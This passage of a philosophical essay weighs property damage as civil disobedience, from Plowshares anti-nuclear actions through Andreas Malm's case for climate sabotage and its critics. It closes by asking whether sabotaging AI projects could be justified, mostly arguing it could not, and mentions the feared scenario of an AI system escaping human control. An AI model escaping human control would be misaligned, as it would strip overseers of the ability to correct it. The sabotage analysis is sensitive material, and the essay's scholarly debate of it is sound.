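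American courts have been much less receptive. On 28 July 2012 Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two army veterans, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed, broke into Y-12, a complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the government stores highly enriched uranium. They called their group Transform Now Plowshares. According to the appeal court's opinion, *United States of America v. Michael R. Walli* (FindLaw), they painted slogans, splashed blood, sang hymns and struck the corner of the storage building with small hammers. When a guard finally arrived, they offered him bread, read him a message about turning weapons into something life-giving, and surrendered.

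The court put the damage at about $8,000, though the trial judge had ordered the three to pay $52,953 (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2014). The government also shut the facility for 15 days while it investigated how three unarmed people had got so far. Prosecutors originally charged the three with trespass and damage to property. When the three refused to plead guilty, prosecutors dropped the trespass charge, a misdemeanour, and added sabotage. The jury convicted them, and the judge sentenced Rice to 35 months and the men to 62. In May 2015 the appeal court upheld the convictions for damaging property but reversed those for sabotage, because the three had not meant to weaken the country's ability to fight. *U.S. appeals court orders release of nun after overturning conviction* (Skinner, 2015) reports that a week later the court ordered their immediate release.

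The seven who entered the Kings Bay base in Georgia chose 4 April 2018, the fiftieth anniversary of Martin Luther King's assassination. The base is the home port of submarines that carry Trident nuclear missiles. The seven included Elizabeth McAlister, Philip Berrigan's widow, and Martha Hennessy, a granddaughter of Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, members of the group hammered on a display of old missiles, painted religious and antinuclear messages, poured blood, and taped an "indictment" of the government to a door.

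The government charged all seven with conspiracy, trespass and two kinds of property damage. They asked the court to dismiss the case under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which bars the federal government from substantially burdening someone's religious practice unless doing so is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. They suggested, among other things, that the Navy could have set aside a place on the base for symbolic disarmament. The courts replied that this would not have accommodated what the seven did, which was to enter without permission and damage things. The courts had a point, since symbolic disarmament with the Navy's permission would have made a different statement.

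The judge also barred them from arguing that they had broken the law to prevent the greater crime of nuclear war, and a jury convicted them on all counts in October 2019. Three of them, sentenced to between ten and fourteen months, took the religious freedom argument to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear it in June 2022 (SCOTUSblog, *Grady v. United States*, 2022).

The punishments were not proportionate to the damage. The two groups that did the most expensive damage went free, while two of the three people who did about $8,000 in damage received sentences of more than five years. The outcomes differed mostly because of what each court allowed the jury to consider. None of the juries had to decide whether the defendants had been violent.

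### "Some property has no right to exist"

Plowshares activists prefer to call their actions disarmament. Nuclear Resister's *Federal judge hears Kings Bay Plowshares’ motion to dismiss charges under RFRA* (2019) reports that the defence saw the action as symbolic disarmament, while the government saw it as destruction of property. The activists' view follows from the Berrigans' claim, made in defence of the draft raids, that "some property has no right to exist".

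Johnson gives the ovens in Hitler's concentration camps as an example. In its 1986 manual, the War Resisters League listed nuclear weapons, napalm and electric chairs. It called the fences around military bases neutral in themselves, but said they served only to protect facilities that harm everyone. The League accepted cutting them calmly and deliberately, and added that nobody was suggesting blowing things up.

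The slogan makes more sense as a claim about owners than about objects, since no object has a right to exist. If a thing's only use is a grave wrong, perhaps nobody can have a right to own it, and breaking it violates nobody's rights. On Morreall's broad definition, which makes violence a violation of rights, hammering on a warhead would then be no more violent than smashing a junked car. Defenders of the narrow definition don't need the slogan, because they don't count breaking an unattended machine as violent even if the owner has every right to it.

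The example of the camp ovens makes the slogan persuasive because no decent person defends them, but nuclear weapons have had many sincere defenders. Henry recalls that Pope John Paul II said in 1982 that nuclear deterrence was morally acceptable as a step toward disarmament, and that Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons in 2017. Berrigan's admirers can reasonably see this change as a vindication, but it also means that when the Plowshares Eight announced that the nose cones had no right to exist, they went some way beyond their own Church's teaching.

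The slogan also seems to justify more damage than Plowshares activists do, since if a warhead has no right to exist, they could destroy it rather than dent it. The limits on Plowshares damage come from another idea, that a movement should not become like the thing it opposes. Daniel Berrigan wrote, in a passage that Johnson quotes, that a revolution deserves attention only to the extent that it keeps clear of "the plague it promised to heal".

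At least one Plowshares group came closer to acting on the slogan. In 1984 Carl Kabat, one of the original eight, and others used a jackhammer on the lid of a missile silo. He testified that they had done everything they could to make the weapon unusable. They also hung banners and sang hymns, but this was sabotage as much as symbolic damage. Kabat received an 18-year sentence, one of the longest in the movement's history.

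### Objections from Dorothy Day and Thomas Merton

The strongest criticism came from the Berrigans' friends, including Dorothy Day. Day did not object to breaking the law. She had joined draft-card burners in New York in 1965 and spoken in their support, according to a page from Macaulay Honors College. But the files at Catonsville, unlike the draft cards, were not in the keeping of the people who destroyed them.

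Day set out her position in *Dan Berrigan in Rochester* in December 1970, after eight people had destroyed draft files in Rochester, New York. She explained that the Catholic Worker did not take part in such actions because it knew what it was like to be their target. Right-wing groups had beaten its people, destroyed its mailing lists and burned its houses and barns. She appealed to the golden rule, that people should not do to others what they would not want done to them. She acknowledged that burning paper was nothing like burning children, but maintained, in words Henry quotes, that "these actions are not ours."

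The mailing lists are the strongest example in her argument. A mailing list is a set of records, like a draft file, and the people who destroyed the Catholic Worker's lists presumably thought the lists served a cause with no right to exist. The Berrigans stood by their slogan and said they were attacking "idolatrous things", but the vandals could have used the same defence. That defence depends entirely on who is right about the object, and people look to a rule of nonviolence partly because they can't agree about that.

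The Berrigans could have given a better reply. The people who burned the Catholic Worker's barns were trying to frighten its members and presumably hoped to get away with it, whereas the Catonsville Nine stood by the fire and gave their names. If Day's opponents had come in daylight, burned one mailing list, apologised and waited for the police, she would still have lost the list, but she would have had much less reason to fear them. This doesn't completely answer the objection from the golden rule, since she still wouldn't have wanted them to burn the list.

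Thomas Merton, a Trappist monk and writer who was close to Daniel Berrigan, feared, according to Henry, that violence against property could easily escalate into violence against people, and that the raids might do more harm than good in the long run. Merton died in December 1968, when the raids had only begun.

Later history gives Merton some support. In 1970 four opponents of the war set off a bomb at a university after hours and killed a graduate student who was working late, a case that Marcou recalls. Critics used the death to discredit the whole antiwar movement. But the bombers had not come out of the Catholic raids, and the Plowshares activists, who had, kept to hammers and blood for decades. Their damage became more expensive, and Kabat's group brought heavier tools, but they did not move on to attacking people. Merton's fear therefore seems justified for a broad movement in which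 anyone can decide that the next step is acceptable, but less so for a few people who have spent months agreeing on what they will not do.

Neither critic broke with the Berrigans. In the article containing her objection, Day told the brothers, who were in prison, that her community thought of them and prayed for them every day. She called the Rochester defendants remarkable and mentioned that two of them had refused bail and stayed in jail until the trial.

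### What waiting for arrest adds

Plowshares activists consider it important to stay at the scene and face arrest, but not everyone in the peace movement has seen value in going to jail. Rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel, who campaigned against the Vietnam War alongside Daniel Berrigan, thought it was a waste of time.

Staying to wait for the police cannot turn a violent act into a nonviolent one. A man who breaks someone's jaw has acted violently even if he then waits to be arrested. Sharp, Morreall, Adams and Marcou define violence very differently, but all of them judge the act and what the person meant or risked by it, not what the person did next. Adams also separates violence that is part of the lawbreaking from violence that only follows it, such as a fight during a later arrest, and holds that only the former affects whether the protest was civil disobedience. By the same reasoning, cooperating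 with the police afterward presumably cannot make a violent protest peaceful.

Staying at the scene does matter to whether the act was civil. Rawls thought accepting the penalty helps convince other people of a protester's sincerity. Protesters who break things need this help more than those who sit down in the road, because someone who finds a damaged aircraft will think of vandalism before a protest inspired by Isaiah. Adams does not require protesters to give their names or accept punishment, but he thinks those who use violence against property will probably need to do something of the kind, because the violence can so easily obscure the principle behind it. Marcou also leaves accepting punishment out of his definition, but he treats protesters' willingness to identify themselves as one of the things that shape how the public sees the damage.

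Openness can still affect whether anyone is in danger, and so, on a definition like Marcou's, whether the damage is violent. If the Seeds of Hope women had gone home quietly, the next person to fly the Hawk might not have known it was damaged. By reporting themselves, they made sure the damage was known. The same goes for anything people rely on without checking each time, including software. Secrecy can also frighten people. Employees who find that an unknown person has wrecked their equipment may well wonder what will happen next, but a guard who meets a nun offering him bread has less to fear.

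This openness has limits, because a Plowshares group would be stopped if it told the guards beforehand. The Department of Justice emphasized the "secret planning" before Kings Bay and the entry under cover of darkness. Gandhi would probably have objected too, since he rejected secrecy even for people who were ready to face the consequences. Other activists have taken longer to come forward, including Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, two Catholic Workers who damaged an oil pipeline and admitted it publicly only months after they had begun.

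Not all of them have accepted punishment, either. Plowshares defendants usually plead not guilty, which is compatible with accepting punishment, because people can argue for acquittal and still submit to the court's judgment. But some of the draft raiders jumped bail, and Daniel Berrigan went into hiding in 1970 instead of reporting to prison. The FBI took four months to find him. By Rawls's standard he was no longer acting as a civil disobedient, but his flight did not change whether burning draft files two years earlier had been violent.

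### Why breaking things differs from hurting people

Philosophers who accept limited damage have to explain why the reasons against attacking people do not also protect people's belongings. Adams offers the fullest explanation. He thinks that attacking people means treating force as a proper way to settle disagreements, and that the strongest would control any community that settled its disagreements this way. Objects are not members of the community, so destroying one doesn't exclude anyone from it.

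Adams supports this by comparing property damage to strikes, sit-ins and blocked roads, which all cost other people money and in some cases interfere with their rights. If imposing a loss on someone meant treating them as an outsider, hardly any disobedience would count as civil. He doesn't see why a loss caused by breaking something should be so different.

One of Adams's examples is the police car that protesters burned in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, after a police officer killed Michael Brown. The US Justice Department later found that the local authorities had been violating residents' constitutional rights on a large scale. Adams accepts that burning the car was violent but thinks it could count as civil disobedience, because the car was a precise symbol of what the protesters condemned. He doesn't rule out destroying private property either. He suggests that in a country with extreme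 inequality, protesters could destroy a plutocrat's gold-encrusted jet without treating the plutocrat as an outsider, so long as they didn't threaten him. He makes an exception for what people need to take part in a community at all, such as their only shelter or their last food, because destroying those is an attack on the person.

Adams's explanation works well for Plowshares damage, but less well for damage that achieves its purpose. If force is objectionable because it replaces argument, then destroying the thing in dispute seems objectionable for the same reason. Denting a nose cone doesn't settle the dispute, because the manufacturer can make another and the public can go on arguing about nuclear weapons. But anyone who had destroyed all 24 Hawks that Indonesia had ordered would have decided the matter alone, at least for a while.

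Adams could answer that a successful blockade also decides things by pressure, and he accepts that civil disobedience can be coercive. But a blockade ends when the protesters go home, whereas winning the argument afterwards doesn't undo destruction. The small scale of most Plowshares damage therefore seems to matter more than Adams allows.

Scheuerman puts more weight on scale, and the damage he is prepared to call nonviolent is minor and has a clear message. According to Adams, Scheuerman also reads Rawls's respect for law as respect for the ideal of the rule of law, which protesters can have even when the actual laws are very unjust. Someone who dents a missile and then answers for it in open court fits that reading well. Adams finds the reading slightly too demanding, because anarchists reject legal institutions altogether and he wants to allow that they can be civil disobedients.

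The philosopher Tony Milligan, who published a book on civil disobedience in 2013, also sees a basic moral difference between violence against people and violence against things. Marcou cites him to support the idea that destructive protest can show how urgent a problem is, or how sincere the protesters are. Both points favour the Plowshares groups. Nuclear Resister quotes the actor Martin Sheen making much the same point about sincerity when he came to support the Kings Bay defendants: "If what you believe doesn't cost you anything, then what is it good for?"

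### Marcou's two tests

Marcou thinks the Plowshares activists who hammered on the Hawk were violent, because he counts force meant to do more than trivial harm to property as violence. Painting a slogan on a wall probably isn't violent on his definition. He still agrees with the activists that property damage can be civil disobedience, because he thinks civil disobedience can include some violent damage. The dispute over whether the hammering was nonviolent is therefore less important than it looks.

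Adams and Morreall object to property damage when it is in some way an attack on a person. Marcou thinks this is too generous, because a crowd could wreck a street of empty shops at night without attacking anyone in this sense. He presumes instead that damage beyond the trivial and purely symbolic is not civil disobedience unless it passes two tests. Under the safeguarding test, the people who do the damage must not intend to injure anyone or be reckless about it. Under the communication test, the damage must itself express a political message. Damage that fails either test is not necessarily wrong, but it can't be justified as civil disobedience.

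He also thinks protesters should deliver their message without breaking anything if that would have a similar effect. But he doesn't think they have to prove that they have tried everything else, since damage may be the best way to show that a problem is urgent. A critic could ask whether a vigil at the gates of Kings Bay would have done as well, but far fewer people would probably have heard about it.

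Plowshares actions easily pass the communication test. Marcou gives a similar example. In the early 1980s, after the Illinois state senate voted down an equal rights amendment, a group of women wrote the names of the governor and hostile legislators in pig's blood on the marble floor outside the legislative chamber. The blood represented the death of the amendment and the women who suffered without legal equality. Some people found the protest disgusting, but it was easy to distinguish from ordinary vandalism.

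The safeguarding test is harder for the American cases to meet. Guards at Y-12 and Kings Bay had authority to shoot intruders, and the trial court found that the Kings Bay break-in could easily have ended in deaths. The defendants' lawyers, in a brief posted by Kings Bay Plowshares 7 (2019), described the danger as accidental injury, "not caused by any violent action by these nonviolent defendants". That is partly fair, because the protesters were mostly risking their own lives, they carried no weapons, and the guards took them into custody peacefully. Still, a guard who fires in the dark may hit a colleague, and one who kills an elderly nun has to live with it. The activists probably pass the test, because they did a lot to make themselves look harmless, but they pass less clearly than the hymns and the bread suggest.

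Marcou then applies the tests to ecotage, meaning sabotage to protect animals or the environment. This is a much harder case than Plowshares because ecoteurs often do a great deal of damage and mainly want to stop something. Marcou quotes Milligan, who says the purpose of ecotage is "the immediate prevention of harm" and not public petitioning.

Marcou thinks that ecotage generally passes the safeguarding test. According to a well-known handbook, activists must never direct ecotage at living things, and Marcou notes that they abandoned or changed tactics that had injured people. The best known of these tactics is tree spiking, which can hurt the workers who later cut the timber. Marcou describes these injuries as negligent, which seems too lenient. Someone who spikes a tree that others will saw must have some idea that it could hurt them, and Marcou defines recklessness as knowingly taking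 an unjustified risk.

The communication test is more contentious. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that protesters who only make a policy more burdensome until the majority gives it up are using "civil blackmail", not persuasion. Marcou replies that Dworkin's category is too wide, because it covers both blocking a road and destroying machinery. He points out that nearly all effective protest applies some pressure, and that King regarded persuasion and coercion as complementary. In his view, protesters who destroy a machine that damages the environment use that act to tell the public that the damage is unjust and to reproach the government for allowing it.

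Raz would reject this for another reason. He held that civil disobedience can only be directed against the government, which would exclude wrecking a company's equipment. Marcou answers that companies operate under laws that authorise and protect what they do, so an attack on their equipment also challenges the state. The Hawk, for example, belonged to a private manufacturer but could not have gone to Indonesia without the British government's permission. But Marcou insists that the damaged property be clearly linked to the wrong, and finds damage to unconnected private property much harder to excuse.

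His argument shows that an act can both stop something and communicate a message. But it also makes the communication test fairly easy to pass, since damaging almost any well-chosen target will express disapproval of what the target is used for. His remaining condition is that everyone be able to recognise the motive. People can recognise it when they hear that someone has wrecked a bulldozer at the edge of a threatened forest, but not if the owner mistakes the damage for a breakdown, or keeps it quiet and nobody ever claims responsibility.

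## Andreas Malm's case for sabotage, and his critics

Marcou asks when sabotage can count as civil disobedience, while Andreas Malm, a climate scholar and activist, is more interested in whether it would help. In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, Malm (2021) argues that the climate movement should start damaging the equipment that extracts and burns fossil fuels, because milder methods have been too slow. The book isn't a manual, despite its title. In *On Andreas Malm's How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, a set of mostly critical essays in the *Journal of Pacifism and Nonviolence*, Martin, Christoyannopoulos and colleagues (2024) think a more accurate title would have been *Why the Climate Movement Needs Sabotage in its Repertoire*.

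### The argument

Malm was in Berlin in 1995 for the first of the United Nations' yearly climate summits. On the last day he and about 500 other activists blocked the gates and chanted for action, and the delegates left by a back door. By his figures, the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions have since grown by some 60 per cent. He never sets out his argument as a list, but it amounts to this:

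1. Burning fossil fuels does grave and lasting harm, mostly to poor people who did little to cause it, and little time is left to limit it.
2. Peaceful protest has not cut emissions, and on its own it probably won't do so in time.
3. The past movements that climate activists cite as proof that peaceful protest works were less peaceful than people remember.
4. Damage to fossil fuel equipment can deter investment in it and push governments to ban new equipment and retire the old.
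5. Destroying such equipment without hurting anyone is a much smaller wrong than letting it run.

Malm concludes that the movement should add sabotage to its mass protests, which he still considers the main way forward.

The claim about investment relies on a 2019 study in *Nature* by Dan Tong and colleagues. They found that the world could still limit warming to 1.5°C if it stopped building equipment that emits carbon dioxide and also retired much of the existing equipment early. Owners usually expect a power plant or pipeline to run for about forty years, so they won't close it early by choice. Malm therefore thinks activists should announce a ban on new carbon-emitting equipment themselves and enforce it by damaging enough of that equipment to make investors take the risk seriously. He dismisses as a pipe dream the idea that activists could make the whole change themselves, and says that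 only governments can carry it out in the end.

### Whether Malm calls sabotage violence

Malm counts property destruction as violence when someone deliberately uses physical force to injure a thing against its owner's wishes. He admires Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, the Catholic Workers who damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline, but he rejects their claim that they acted nonviolently. His main reason is that most people wouldn't accept it. If a crowd smashed every shop on the Champs-Élysées, he says, trying to persuade the world that this was nonviolence would be "a waste of rhetorical effort".

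But he insists that violence against things is "different in kind" from violence against people. Nobody can be cruel to a car or make it cry. The owner suffers a loss, but only indirectly, and even a man who loves his car should admit that slashing its tyres is not like slashing his lungs. Malm makes one exception, for things people need to survive, because poisoning a village's groundwater or burning a family's last olive trees comes close to attacking the people themselves. Adams makes much the same exception for someone's only shelter or last food.

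Because the definition requires physical force, deleting a company's AI model might not be violent on Malm's view, even if the company lost far more than it would from a broken machine.

Critics doubt that Malm should have conceded that property damage is violence. A commenter on Crooked Timber's *What to do about climate change (3)* (2022), an essay on an academic group blog, asked why he would, since one can damage a pipeline without agreeing that this is violence. In the journal's forum, the political scientists Antoine Durance and Manuel Cervera-Marzal warn that activists who embrace the word make it easier for others to call them terrorists. Malm rejects that label, restricting terrorism to the indiscriminate killing of civilians to spread terror. He says that politicians have loaded the word "terrorism" too heavily for ordinary usage to count. But one could say the same of "violence",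 so it's odd that he follows ordinary usage for one word and not the other.

Malm may also have given up more than he needed to. Scheuerman (2022), in *Good-Bye to Nonviolence?*, argues that Rawls and other liberals of his time allowed for limited lawbreaking that damages property without injuring people. If he is right, one can defend some property damage within the tradition of civil disobedience. That probably wouldn't cover what Malm proposes, though, since destroying enough equipment to frighten investors is hardly limited.

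### The limits he sets, and the tyres of Stockholm

Malm says that even a revolutionary Marxist should regard destroying property as wrong unless there is a strong reason for it. To decide what counts as a strong reason, he draws on the political theorist William Smith, who excludes property damage from civil disobedience but thinks more forceful direct action can sometimes be right. Smith's conditions are that the practice activists oppose threatens serious and irreversible harm, that milder methods have failed because the problem runs deep, and ideally that the wrongdoers are violating some agreement or charter. He allows that the harm may be so severe or urgent that activists need no further justification. Malm thinks climate activists can easily meet all three conditions, citing the Paris Agreement for the third.

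Malm then adds limits on how activists should act:

- They must not endanger life, and should warn people of any risk of injury.
- They should not harass or intimidate people, and should avoid harming the environment.
- They should choose targets that clearly contribute to the problem, and spare what poor people depend on.
- They should be able to explain each act to a good part of the public, and stop if the damage is hurting the movement.

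Malm borrows his rule against taking life from the armed wing of the African National Congress, which Nelson Mandela first commanded and which began with sabotage. He also says it would be a very bad idea to assassinate a coal executive. When asked whether anyone can guarantee such restraint, he answers "Obviously not."

His evidence that restraint is possible comes mostly from the radical environmental and animal groups of the 1980s and 1990s. Michael Loadenthal, a scholar who catalogued about 27,100 of their actions between 1973 and 2010, found that 99.9 per cent injured nobody. Four people died, all killed by attackers who belonged to no group. But graffiti was the most common kind of damage, so the record is weak evidence about the risks of attacking a pipeline. Oil and Gas Investor, a trade publication with an obvious interest in the matter, objects that damaged pipelines can hurt people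 and pollute land. Its example is a 1978 bombing of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, which spilled about 14,000 barrels of crude oil. Sabotaging a working oil pipeline might well violate Malm's rule against harming the environment.

The campaign that Malm knows best was much gentler. One night in July 2007 he and others walked through Östermalm, the richest district of Stockholm, and let the air out of the tyres of sixty SUVs. They left leaflets telling the owners not to take it personally. The leaflets explained how much fuel the cars burned and pointed out that the owners could easily take public transport. The idea spread to other Swedish cities, and by December the activists had counted more than 1,500 SUVs. They told imitators to leave alone the vehicles of tradespeople and people with disabilities. (The forum's introduction says that they slashed the tyres, but Malm says they only deflated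 them and did no lasting damage.)

Malm chose SUVs because he thinks the emissions of the rich are the least excusable. He relies on the philosopher Henry Shue, who distinguished emissions people need to live from emissions that come from luxuries. A poor family that cooks with coal may have no alternative, while the owner of a superyacht could give it up without real hardship.

Some owners sent death threats, and one wrote that he would have killed the activists if he had caught them. Malm reports that Volvo's SUV sales in Sweden rose in the first half of the year and fell by 27 per cent in the second, and that the activists took some of the credit. The fall is weak evidence that the activists reduced sales, since car sales fall for many reasons. In the forum, Brian Martin points out that Malm reports no follow-up with the owners, so readers can't tell whether any of them switched to smaller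 cars.

The activists ended the campaign after a couple of reports that owners had driven off despite the leaflets. Icy roads were on the way, and the activists didn't want to put lives at risk. They followed Malm's rule, but they had also discovered that even a prank with a written warning could endanger people once the owner drove the car.

### Whether peaceful protest has failed

Emissions rose while people protested peacefully, but Alexandre Christoyannopoulos, a scholar of pacifism, points out in the forum that this doesn't show that peaceful protest was the reason, or that emissions would have risen less if some of the protesters had been saboteurs. Protesters who topple a dictator need to change the minds of fairly few people in one country, while climate activists need governments, energy companies, banks and ordinary consumers to change course nearly everywhere, which no campaign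 of any kind has achieved. The climate movement may have failed so far because its task is so large.

Others think activists have barely started. Crooked Timber argues that many kinds of activism, on a much larger scale, might achieve the same results, and that people who reject violence still have a duty to join in. Martin lists tactics the movement has hardly tried, such as trade union bans on work that harms the climate and teams of volunteers who insulate poor people's homes without permission. Both these tactics and deflating tyres sound rather modest next to the problem.

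Malm calls this the objection from time, and replies that the movement has been too patient, if anything. He quotes the British journalist George Monbiot, who wrote in 2003 that people governed by reason would already be on the barricades. This is a fair reply to anyone who recommends another decade of the same tactics, but it shows only that the movement needs something quicker. Isak Svensson, a peace researcher in the forum, points out that violence can delay an uprising, because repression and public backlash set off cycles of escalation.

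Malm's book also describes several successes for peaceful protest. In Germany, Ende Gelände, a network whose members occupy coal mines in their thousands, pushed coal up the political agenda until a national commission set 2038 as the deadline for ending its use. In Sweden, 500 people who had promised not to damage anything blockaded a harbour to stop a new gas terminal. While Malm was writing, the government rejected the project, citing the protests directly. He celebrates this win and even suggests that the climate camp, where activists gather to prepare such blockades, may have more potential than any other tactic. He thinks the wins are too small and too slow, and he is plainly right about the world's total emissions. Still, the gas terminal is the only infrastructure project that his book shows a government cancelling because of a campaign he took part in, and that campaign used a peaceful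 blockade.

### The suffragettes, and what made past movements win

Activists who insist on nonviolence often appeal to history. Members of Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group, earned the nickname "the new suffragettes" after the group shut down much of central London in April 2019. Malm replies that the original suffragettes committed arson.

The Women's Social and Political Union, the suffragettes' organization, began in 1903 under the slogan "Deeds not words". Its members took up window-breaking in 1908, and in March 1912 they smashed shop fronts across central London. In early 1913 they turned to arson, and over the next year and a half they claimed 337 attacks on villas, churches, post offices and many other places. Malm writes that they burned only empty buildings and killed nobody. He also mentions that they planted bombs along the routes of royal visits and attacked politicians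 with dog whips, so they aren't a very good model for a campaign that harms only things.

Malm is clearly right that the suffragettes weren't peaceful, but that doesn't show their arson helped. Martin says that Malm assumes it did, and cites George Lakey's argument that women won the vote despite the militants. Malm doesn't quite say that arson won the vote, and he doesn't need to if he is only correcting Extinction Rebellion's history. But he also recommends sabotage, and for that he needs some reason to think the arson worked.

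It is unclear from the dates whether militancy helped women win the vote. The suffragettes called off their attacks when war broke out in August 1914, before they had won it. Parliament gave the vote to most women over thirty in 1918, after more than three years without arson. The militants' defenders can say that ministers remembered the attacks of 1913 and did not want them to resume. Their critics can point to March 1912, when the House of Commons rejected a women's suffrage bill by 14 votes a few weeks after the window-smashing, although it had backed a similar bill by a large majority the year before. That vote isn't conclusive either, because some Irish members opposed the bill to protect their plans for home rule.

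Women in New Zealand, Finland and Norway won the vote before 1914 without anything like the British arson campaign. The comparison is rough, but it shows that arson was not generally necessary. Arson might still have helped in Britain, where governments had resisted for decades, but we can say with confidence only that militancy accompanied the victory.

Martin's general complaint is that Malm treats the violent part of a mixed campaign as the part that mattered. Nearly every violent campaign also uses nonviolent methods, so one could just as easily credit those. Svensson cites the writer Jonathan Schell, who argued that the French and Russian revolutions succeeded mainly through mass refusal to cooperate.

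Malm has a better case with the American civil rights movement, because he can explain how the militants helped. He uses the sociologist Herbert Haines's idea of the radical flank effect, the effect that a movement's more extreme wing has on its moderates. In 1963 a riot followed white supremacist bombings in Birmingham, Alabama. Advisers warned President Kennedy that without major concessions Black Americans would turn to more radical leaders, and the Civil Rights Act followed in 1964. On this account, King got his law partly because the government feared the alternative to him. The argument is plausible, but the riot came in the middle of King's campaign, so it is hard to separate their effects. Malm accepts that a radical flank can also discredit a whole movement. Christoyannopoulos describes the research on the effect as ambivalent.

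Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, whose work inspired Extinction Rebellion, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Malm objects that in many of the campaigns they counted as nonviolent, crowds threw stones or burned police stations. Alexei Anisin, another contributor to the forum, agrees. When he sorted the campaigns more finely, those that mixed peaceful methods with unarmed violence succeeded most often. Svensson cites a study with nearly the opposite result, in which loosely organised movements that took up violence succeeded only 6.8 per cent of the time.

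These figures may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies count different things. Movements may also turn violent because they are already losing, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Almost all this research concerns attempts to overthrow governments or drive out occupiers, and Malm warns that fossil fuels are not like a dictator whom a crowd can chase from office in two weeks. If he is right, the statistics offer little support to either him or his opponents.

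Michael Barker, who published *On Nonviolence* in 2025, defends Malm in part. In *Blowing up Nonviolent Pipelines* he agrees that peaceful versions of history mislead activists, but says that Malm "goes too far" and offers political shortcuts of his own. He also accuses Malm of romanticising violence as a cleansing force in the last paragraph of Malm's book. The charge is serious because the limits Malm sets depend on treating sabotage as a regrettable tool, and people who expect violence to do them good are unlikely to be careful about when to stop.

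### Whether sabotage would move investors and governments

Malm's argument depends on sabotage changing the behaviour of people who own or regulate equipment. Suppose an investor expects a project to make a profit of *P* without sabotage, and sees a probability *p* that saboteurs will cause a loss of *L*. If the investor cares only about the average outcome, the project stops being worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *P*. To deter investment in a very profitable project, saboteurs would have to cause large losses or strike often.

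The evidence that this can happen comes mostly from wars. Malm quotes a trade journal's 2005 complaint that attacks on Iraqi pipelines had scared off oil companies, and describes a Nigerian militia that shut down a third of the country's oil production between 2006 and 2008. But the Iraqi attacks were part of an armed insurgency, and the Nigerian militia kidnapped oil workers. Activists who followed Malm's rules could do neither, and investors may have feared for their staff as much as for their equipment.

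The sabotage that comes closest to his rules has achieved much less. He says that Reznicek and Montoya delayed their pipeline by an uncertain number of months, and they went to prison for years. Malm concedes that the 27,100 actions Loadenthal counted achieved little if anything, because the people who carried them out had no connection to a mass movement. He is proposing restrained sabotage alongside a mass movement, which hardly anyone has tried, and he can't cite a clear case where it deterred investment. The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni seems to have something like this in mind in *Is Sabotage a Pipe Dream?* (2022), where she calls it "oddly comforting" to think that blowing up a pipeline would succeed where movements have failed.

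Malm's view of governments is another difficulty. He writes that the ruling classes are constitutionally incapable of responding to the crisis except by making it worse, yet his plan ends with states banning new equipment and closing the old. If he replies that pressure can force states to act, as it did during the civil rights movement, then his claim about the ruling classes is too strong, and peaceful pressure might work too. Scheuerman (2023), in *How Not to Defend Blowing Up a Pipeline*, also finds tensions that muddle Malm's analysis, and thinks Malm attacks nonviolent protest unfairly and leaves some of his central ideas unexplained.

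Svensson argues that violence tends to weaken a movement because it attracts fewer participants, makes alliances with unions, churches and student groups harder, and discourages officials and police from changing sides. Daniel Sherrell, an American climate campaigner, similarly argued against Malm in *The Nation* that sabotage would reduce the movement's power. Martin adds that protesters often gain sympathy when the police beat them, because onlookers see an injustice, whereas saboteurs look like the aggressors. The political scientist Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham doubts that activists can find targets that most people will accept, because the public disagrees about who is to blame for climate change.

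Malm answers that a movement can divide its labour. A few people can commit sabotage while thousands march, just as nobody complains that firefighting excludes the unfit. He wants moderates to denounce the saboteurs, because governments will only negotiate with moderates who look respectable. He tells saboteurs to expect condemnation, and even to hope for it, but also to stop if they are damaging the cause. The condemnation may be their best evidence that they are. Durance and Cervera-Marzal ask at what point saboteurs should listen to it. Malm admits that the dilemma is real and doesn't resolve it.

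### A pipeline and an AI project

People who believe that advanced AI could kill many people may find much of this argument familiar, because they too think that the danger is grave, time is short and governments are doing too little. But Malm's argument relies heavily on facts about carbon dioxide that have no clear equivalent in AI.

A working pipeline does harm continuously, because people burn the oil it carries and this raises the level of carbon dioxide in the air. Malm gives that level as 363 parts per million in April 1995 and more than 410 in April 2018. AI already does some kinds of harm, but the gravest one people fear, that a future system will escape human control and cause a catastrophe, has not happened. Nobody can measure how much closer a particular training run brings it, and well-informed people disagree about whether it will ever happen.

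The contrast isn't complete, because Malm says climate activists also act on a forecast. The suffragettes had already suffered the injustice they were fighting, whereas the worst of global warming is still to come. But the climate forecast extends a trend that thermometers already record, while the AI forecast concerns systems that nobody has built yet and relies on theory and the behaviour of present systems. Rawls was wary of civil disobedience based on such beliefs.

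Sabotage would also affect the two dangers differently. Warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide that everyone emits, so Malm can say that every gigaton matters. Closing one pipeline does some good even if the others stay open, as long as other suppliers don't make up all of the difference. The AI catastrophe that people fear could come from a single system, so its timing depends on when the first developer builds that system. If the leading company would build it at time *T*₁ and its closest rival at *T*₂, sabotage that sets the leader back by *d* delays the system by only the smaller of *d* and *T*₂ − *T*₁. If the rival is two months behind, destroying a year of the leader's work delays the system by two months.

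Two months could be valuable if governments or safety researchers used them well, but the sabotage might also put a less careful company ahead. The calculation also assumes that every project is equally dangerous once it succeeds, which some people who fear AI would dispute. Malm's reasoning better fits other harms from AI that build up gradually, such as fraud or job losses, though few people would destroy a model to prevent them.

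The claim that peaceful protest has failed is harder to make about AI. Malm could look back on 25 years of summits and marches, while organised protest against advanced AI is only a few years old. Someone who expects a catastrophe very soon will say there is no time for a 25-year trial. That may be true, but they would then have to show that peaceful protest *will* fail, which is much harder than showing that it already has.

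The case for sabotage based on past movements is no stronger for AI than for pipelines, and is probably weaker. Malm thinks that a radical flank helps when it accompanies a mass movement, and that the ecological saboteurs achieved little because they lacked one. A small group that attacked AI projects before a large movement existed would repeat what he regards as their mistake.

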